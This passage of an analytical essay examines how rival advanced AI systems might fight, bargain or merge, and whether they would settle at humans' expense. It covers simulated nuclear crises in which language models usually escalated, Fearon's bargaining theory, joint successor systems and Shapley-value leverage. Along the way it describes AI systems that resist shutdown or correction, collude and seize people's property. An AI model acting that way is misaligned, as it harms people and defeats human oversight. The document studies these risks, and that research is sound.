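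Two AI systems would be much more alike. Both would have data centres, chips and stored copies, so each could answer an attack in kind. Rules such as "no physical attacks on data centres" or "no erasing of stored copies" might work between them as "no nuclear weapons" has worked between states. These rules would do little to protect anyone without a data centre. They could even put people in more danger, because a system that wanted to put pressure on its rival without breaking the rules would need another target.

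Software may also offer few clear lines. Setting fire to a data centre crosses an obvious one, but sabotage can slow its computers by 1%, 2% or 10%, and none of these figures stands out as a limit. MIRI sees the same difficulty in drawing a red line for AI research, since each small improvement looks much like the last. Systems with different designs might also notice different lines. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to coordinate against people, but those differences could also make it harder for them to limit a war with each other.

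AI systems trained on human writing might at least recognize the same limits on war that people have written about, including national borders and the difference between soldiers and civilians. If two systems each expected the other to notice a country's border, they might use it to contain a fight. As a side effect, this would make only the people outside that country safer.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

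Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the player who made the choice knew about the change.

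At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

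All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional fighting, although they usually used them anyway. They were much more reluctant to start an all-out nuclear war, and Claude never did. Payne concludes that the models put their main stopping point at a much higher level of escalation than human strategists have. This is some evidence that systems trained on human writing can share focal points with each other, but not necessarily the ones people have relied on.

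Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with one, it always used them and won 75% of the time. Gemini twice predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would hold back again, and lost. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. If the deadline explains much of the change, the finding is relevant to fast growth, because a system whose rival is pulling ahead also has limited time to act.

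The results do not show that AI systems would be this reckless with real weapons. The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. But the scoring does not fully explain the recklessness, since GPT-5.2 was cautious under the same scoring when it had no deadline.

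Earlier experiments had broadly similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Newer models have since replaced both those and the three that Payne tested. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That comparison is useful because Payne did not have people play his game, so his results don't show whether they would have been more careful under the same rules.

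Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror that has helped keep people from using nuclear weapons. He also considers a less comfortable explanation, that people have had these weapons for only about 80 years and their restraint might fail too in a bad enough crisis.

Games like these can show which arguments a model produces when someone asks it to play a leader, and how its choices change with the opponent or the deadline. But nothing happens to the model when its imaginary country is destroyed, so the games can't show how much an AI system with aims of its own would fear ruin. In terms of the inequality, the players had a prize to win, but L was mostly fictional.

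### What happens when ruin costs less

The table applies the inequality to five invented situations. Before counting the risk of escalation, the gains are still 30 at the core and 3 in the periphery, except in the last row, where backups have cut the chance of success at the core to 0.2.

| Situation | L | q at the core | q in the periphery | Core contest | Peripheral contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
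| Ruin is a disaster; small contests stay small | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 30 − 200 = −170 | 3 − 1 = **2** |
| Ruin is a disaster; small contests often spread | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 30 − 200 = −170 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Ruin is cheap; small contests stay small | 20 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 30 − 4 = **26** | 3 − 0.02 = **2.98** |
| Ruin is cheap; all contests often spread | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 30 − 18 = **12** | 3 − 4 = −1 |
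| Ruin is cheap; backups make rivals hard to destroy | 20 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 3 − 0.02 = **2.98** |

The first row is the periphery conjecture. In the second row, the rivals are just as afraid of ruin but expect small contests to spread, so they leave the periphery alone.

In the third row, the loss from ruin falls from 1,000 to 20. An attack on the core gains 30 against an expected loss of 4, so the stalemate ends. The peripheral contest is still worthwhile, but it gains far less than attacking the core. In the fourth row, where fighting spreads easily, only the attack on the core is worthwhile.

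The last row may be the worst for people. The rivals have little fear of ruin, but neither can destroy the other, so they remain in a stalemate. A peripheral contest is then worthwhile whenever its chance of escalation is below 0.15, which is fifty times the limit when the loss from ruin was 1,000. The rivals could treat people carelessly with little to fear from each other.

Low fear of escalation can also remove the periphery, as in the third and fourth rows, because rivals willing to attack each other's cores have no need for safer targets. This would not necessarily help people, especially those who live near the computers or share a power grid with them. If one system won, people would face a single power with no rival to restrain it. They might benefit if the two systems damaged each other so badly that neither could dominate afterwards, but only if the war left people enough electricity,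 food and water to live on.

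## Would rival AI systems fight over humans or settle at their expense?

If two AI systems went to war, they would destroy part of what they were fighting over. Both could foresee this, so they would have reason to agree on a division instead, and they might not ask the people whose land and power stations they were dividing. Yudkowsky expects something like this, a balance of power "but not with us in it".

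### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

The earlier example of two rivals who could both gain by dividing a prize worth 100 illustrates a general result in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

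The more a war would harm each side, the wider this range becomes. If the harm to each would outweigh the value of the whole prize, both would prefer any division to fighting. Rivals in a stalemate therefore have many possible deals, but they still have to agree on one and keep to it.

Rival AI systems may fail to agree because each has reason to hide information about its own strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. It could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

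Rivals may also fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that striking first gives a side a 75% chance of winning and that each side loses the equivalent of 20% of the prize in a war. Each side will then leave the other alone only if it has at least 55% of the prize, which no division can give to both.

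Growth creates a similar problem, as Goldstein argued about AI. Fearon adds that a declining side may fight now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to states racing to build superintelligence and treats broken promises as a greater danger than hidden strength.

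Some prizes are hard to divide because they make their owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Chips and power stations also strengthen whoever owns them. But Fearon notes that this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning. Two AI systems could hand over power stations one at a time and keep the balance of power roughly level, but they could not easily divide the only factory that makes a crucial chip.

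Fearon is less convinced that a prize can be truly indivisible. The sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible prizes are another case of the trust problem. To use an example from Clifton in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. This weakens Salib's suggestion that the Cold War lacked a prize the superpowers could divide.

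### Paying with someone else's property

Fearon's calculation includes only the two sides that might fight. Rivals can reach a deal more easily by letting each other take things that belong to neither. European diplomats called this compensation. When Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria, Prussia proposed that all three powers take land from Poland instead of fighting over Russia's gains. In 1772 they took nearly a third of the country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest.

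An invented example shows how AI systems might do the same. Two systems want a chip factory worth 100, which they can't share. Each would have an even chance of winning it in a war but would lose 20 by fighting, so each expects to gain 30. One system could keep the factory and give the other at least 30 from its own resources. Or it could keep the factory and let the other take power stations worth 50 from people who can't stop either of them. One system then gains 100 and the other gains 50, and neither gives up any of its own resources. Being able to take property that people can't defend can thus make AI systems less likely to fight each other, while leaving those people worse off.

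This works only if seizing the stations takes few resources and neither system cares about the stations' owners or needs their cooperation. If the owners could sabotage the stations, for example, the second system might prefer a direct payment.

### Inspecting copies and building a joint successor

AI systems might overcome some of Fearon's obstacles better than governments can. In a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities or better), Clifton points out that software can be copied, so two rivals could each give the other a copy of itself to examine. If a system wanted to hide a weakness, the copies could inspect each other in private and report only what the bargain required, such as each side's odds of winning, an option Japan did not have in 1904.

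The two systems could also replace themselves with a third. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to companies that can either trade or merge. Merged companies have to keep checking that their managers serve the owners. Two AI systems could avoid this by giving the new system a weighted average of their aims and transferring everything they own to it. If one side was stronger, the new system might give that side's aims a weight of 60% and the other's 40%.

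Dai thought two rivals could more easily check a new system while it was being built than prove what code an existing one was running. He concluded that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one. Minds that could rewrite their own aims but not merge might need a trusted third party to check the changes. They could therefore stop joining into larger groups when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

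People would have trouble joining such a merger. According to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, they could not state their values precisely enough to build them into a new system, or check whether anyone else had done so. One of the AI systems could help them, but it would then have to share the gains with them as well.

It is unclear how soon AI systems could do any of this, and no two have yet negotiated the creation of a joint successor. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post, doubts that their values will be explicit formulas that they could average, and notes that a system might deceive others about the code or data it was using. It expects close mergers to come some time after AI systems reach roughly human intelligence, because people evolved to understand one another and developers may not give AI systems the same skill.

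### Where bargains could still fail

Clifton gives several reasons why even very capable systems might fight. If a system spends time making itself easier to inspect, a less open rival could overtake it. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another or design successors. Some systems might be too complex to summarise, so the only way to learn what one would do in a crisis would be to run an expensive simulation of it.

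Even with better ways of making promises, two systems could still end up fighting if they commit to incompatible demands. Suppose each binds itself in advance to fight unless it gets 60 out of 100, hoping the other will settle for 40. Neither can then back down. Clifton suggests backup commitments, under which the two would try a second bargaining procedure if their first demands clashed. They would have to adopt compatible backups before they knew each other's demands.

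A small improvement in the ability to make binding promises could make conflict worse, because it also makes threats more believable. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of groups of AI systems. Their possible remedies include keeping people involved in decisions and limiting how firmly AI systems can bind themselves. They also warn that making each system loyal to its own user doesn't prevent conflict when the users' interests clash.

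Training could produce systems that are unusually willing to fight. Clifton warns that if developers keep whichever system does best relative to its opponents, a system may gain by hurting an opponent even if it does itself some harm. War would be less bad for such a system than Fearon's model assumes, which leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to war.

Most of these obstacles are worst early on, which is unfortunate for people. While AI systems are bad at bargaining with one another, they are more likely to fight, but they still need human workers and suppliers. By the time they can bargain well, they may need people much less.

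### Faster talks between the strong

The *Common-Sense Case* argues that rivals could exclude people without merging or reading each other's code. Talking to each other faster would be enough. In its story of the tribesman and the two industrial nations, his offer to one nation gradually loses value between their meetings. That nation hints at the offer to win an unrelated argument, which makes the other nation suspicious and a trap less likely to work. The other nation can then outbid him.

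In the story, the nations talk more often, and they also have more to offer each other than the tribe does. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that the second advantage matters more. Messages between Washington and Moscow were slow, and Khrushchev could reach Castro through his ambassador in Havana. Castro still had no part in the settlement, because Kennedy could give Khrushchev things that Castro could not.

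People might make up for their slowness in negotiation by having an AI bargain for them. It could follow every exchange and answer in milliseconds, but they would depend on its loyalty and might be unable to tell whether it had made a side deal.

A commenter on the post objected that real software often keeps no memory of its past work. A system might check a patient's treatment, forget it, and assess a building's structure a moment later, so it couldn't carry on a negotiation. The objection is sensible for systems that companies deliberately run without memory, but AISI has already seen an agent leave messages for other agents, and a system acting for itself would have reason to keep records.

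Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivals can settle at a third party's expense without being loyal to each other. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program set prices only to increase its own profit, and the programs could not send each other messages. They still learned to keep prices above the competitive level, so the simulated customers paid more. But this learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly changed, and a contest over the world's power stations would be far less repetitive.

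### A coalition around human interests

Another commenter called the *Common-Sense Case* a strawman because it assumes that none of the AI systems cares about people. This commenter expects many of them to care at least somewhat, which would give systems with otherwise different aims a natural basis for an alliance. The systems that don't care about people might form an opposing alliance, but only out of necessity. The commenter compared the two camps to the democracies and the Axis powers in the Second World War.

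*Cooperation with and between AGI's* discusses a related hope. If developers built an enormous number of AI systems, each with roughly human values and its own random mistakes, the mistakes might cancel out when the systems negotiated. Suppose 100 systems each have a typical error of 10 on some scale. If their errors are independent, the error in their average is about 1. If half the variance comes from a mistake they all share, the error in their average is about 7, and adding more systems barely reduces it. The post calls it wildly optimistic to expect mostly independent mistakes. Systems with similar training are likely to get some of the same things wrong.

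Caring about people might also make a system a less attractive ally. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a system that lets people shut it down or change its aims could not easily merge with one that does not, because merging would give people control over part of the second system's future. If merging is a large advantage, systems that accept human correction could lose to systems that refuse it.

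The wartime comparison is less comforting than the commenter intended. The democracies needed Stalin to defeat Germany. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled Poland's eastern border without a Polish representative, although Polish troops were fighting on their side. Soviet forces already held the land, so Roosevelt and Churchill could have done little to change the outcome. An alliance that cared about people might have to make a similar deal with a powerful system that did not.

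Even so, the commenter's point limits the argument that AI systems would exclude people. If one of two negotiators values people at least somewhat, the other has to offer it something in return for abandoning them. The *Common-Sense Case* is most convincing when developers have failed to make any of the strongest systems value people.

### Two AI systems and humanity: a worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much people's leverage depends on the strength needed to win. Two AI systems, A and B, have 45 units of strength each, and people (H) have 10. Any group with enough strength controls the whole prize.

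The Shapley value measures what each party contributes. To calculate it, we consider every order in which the three parties could join a group one at a time. In each order, the party whose arrival first makes the group strong enough to win gets the credit. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of the orders in which it gets the credit.

| Order of joining | Who gets the credit if 51 wins | Who gets the credit if 60 wins |
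|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | B | B |
| A, H, B | H | B |
| B, A, H | A | A |
| B, H, A | H | A |
| H, A, B | A | B |
| H, B, A | B | A |
| **Shapley values** | **A 1/3, B 1/3, H 1/3** | **A 1/2, B 1/2, H 0** |

If winning takes 51 units, any two of the three can win together, but none can win alone. People then count for as much as either AI system despite being much weaker, rather like the Haudenosaunee between two empires. If defence is stronger and winning takes 60 units, people and one AI system fall short with 55 between them, so people's help no longer decides anything and their value falls to zero. A firmer stalemate between the AI systems can therefore remove people's leverage even though nobody has become weaker.

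People regain their leverage if defence gets stronger still. When winning takes more than 90 units, A and B cannot defeat people even together, so all three parties have to agree, and each again has a value of one third.

The game also qualifies the view in *The Polarity Problem* that several powerful AI systems are likely to be safer for people than one. In either column, a single system with 90 units would need no help from people. Splitting that strength between two systems gives people leverage if winning takes 51 units, but not if it takes 60.

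Shapley values are calculated as if every order of joining a coalition were equally likely, which conflicts with the argument about fast negotiation. Suppose A and B reach each other before either reaches people 80% of the time, and the other four orders have a 5% chance each. If a coalition needs 51 units to win, people get the credit for reaching that total 10% of the time instead of a third.

These values don't predict what each party would receive. When any pair can win, somebody can always upset the existing deal. If A and B agree to split 100 equally, people can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer people 50 to change sides, and so on. The first pair to make binding promises ends this cycle in its own favour, and two AI systems that can merge might well be that pair. The game also leaves out gains short of victory. An AI system might still give something up for 10 extra units if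 they reduced its losses or helped it grow.

### What could keep people in the deal

People would have much more leverage if they controlled something no one could win without. Suppose winning takes both 51 units and access to a chip factory that only people can run. People would then get the credit in four of the six orders, so their value would rise to two thirds even though they still have 10 units of strength.

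That position would also give A and B a shared reason to end their dependence on people. If they learned to run the factory themselves, people's value would fall back to one third, and the two systems' combined value would rise from one third to two thirds. People would also have to act together, because an AI system needs only one supplier willing to sell it chips, and that supplier may not care what happens to everyone else.

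Systems that value human welfare could represent people who have nothing to trade. If system A gives human welfare a weight of 20%, system B gives it none, and the two merge on equal terms, their successor would give it a weight of 10%.

How much people would get from that 10% depends on how the successor values additional resources. If each extra unit of energy is as valuable as the last, the successor does best by spending all of it on the aims with the other 90% of the weight. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, people get some. With logarithmic values, a standard way to model such diminishing returns, they would get exactly 10% of the energy.

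A rival can also blackmail a system that cares about people by threatening them. Clifton describes a partial defence called a surrogate goal. Developers would make the system react to some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, as strongly as it reacts to a threat against people. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and nobody would be hurt if it carried out the threat. The defence works only if the rival believes the harmless threat would be just as effective.

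Legal institutions could give people a place in a deal even with AI systems that don't value them. Salib and Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with different aims would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades, whose total value over time would exceed what either could gain from war. They think that giving AI systems only a right to be free from cruelty would change little, because the systems would still have little to lose by attacking.

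The same rights might help two AI systems deal with each other. Courts could enforce their contracts, and a neutral human institution could act as the trusted third party that Dai thought they might lack. If both systems relied on that institution, each would have reason to protect it from the other. Salib and Goldstein's model has only two sides, so extending it to rival AI systems is an inference.

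*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* rejects Robin Hanson's similar hope that humans and robots could share the same laws, because AI systems that merged would not need law to keep the peace between them. If AI systems could inspect each other reliably, they would not need a human referee either. Property rights would also let AI systems buy the land and power stations that give people some of their leverage.

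Even while AI systems used courts, people might struggle to keep up. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* raises the possibility that AI systems would refuse to deal with someone who missed a deadline by five seconds. It compares people to the Amish, who thrive in North America under laws made mostly by others but could not preserve their way of life in Europe.

Goldstein would go further and let AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, so that they would have less reason to fight for what they wanted. A shared democracy would have to decide how to count copies of an AI system. If each copy had a vote, a system could outvote humans by copying itself, but if all its copies shared one vote, it might see little reason to accept a loss. The proposal also would not restrain AI systems far more powerful than people,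 which in Goldstein's view would have as little need to bargain with humans as a person has to bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.
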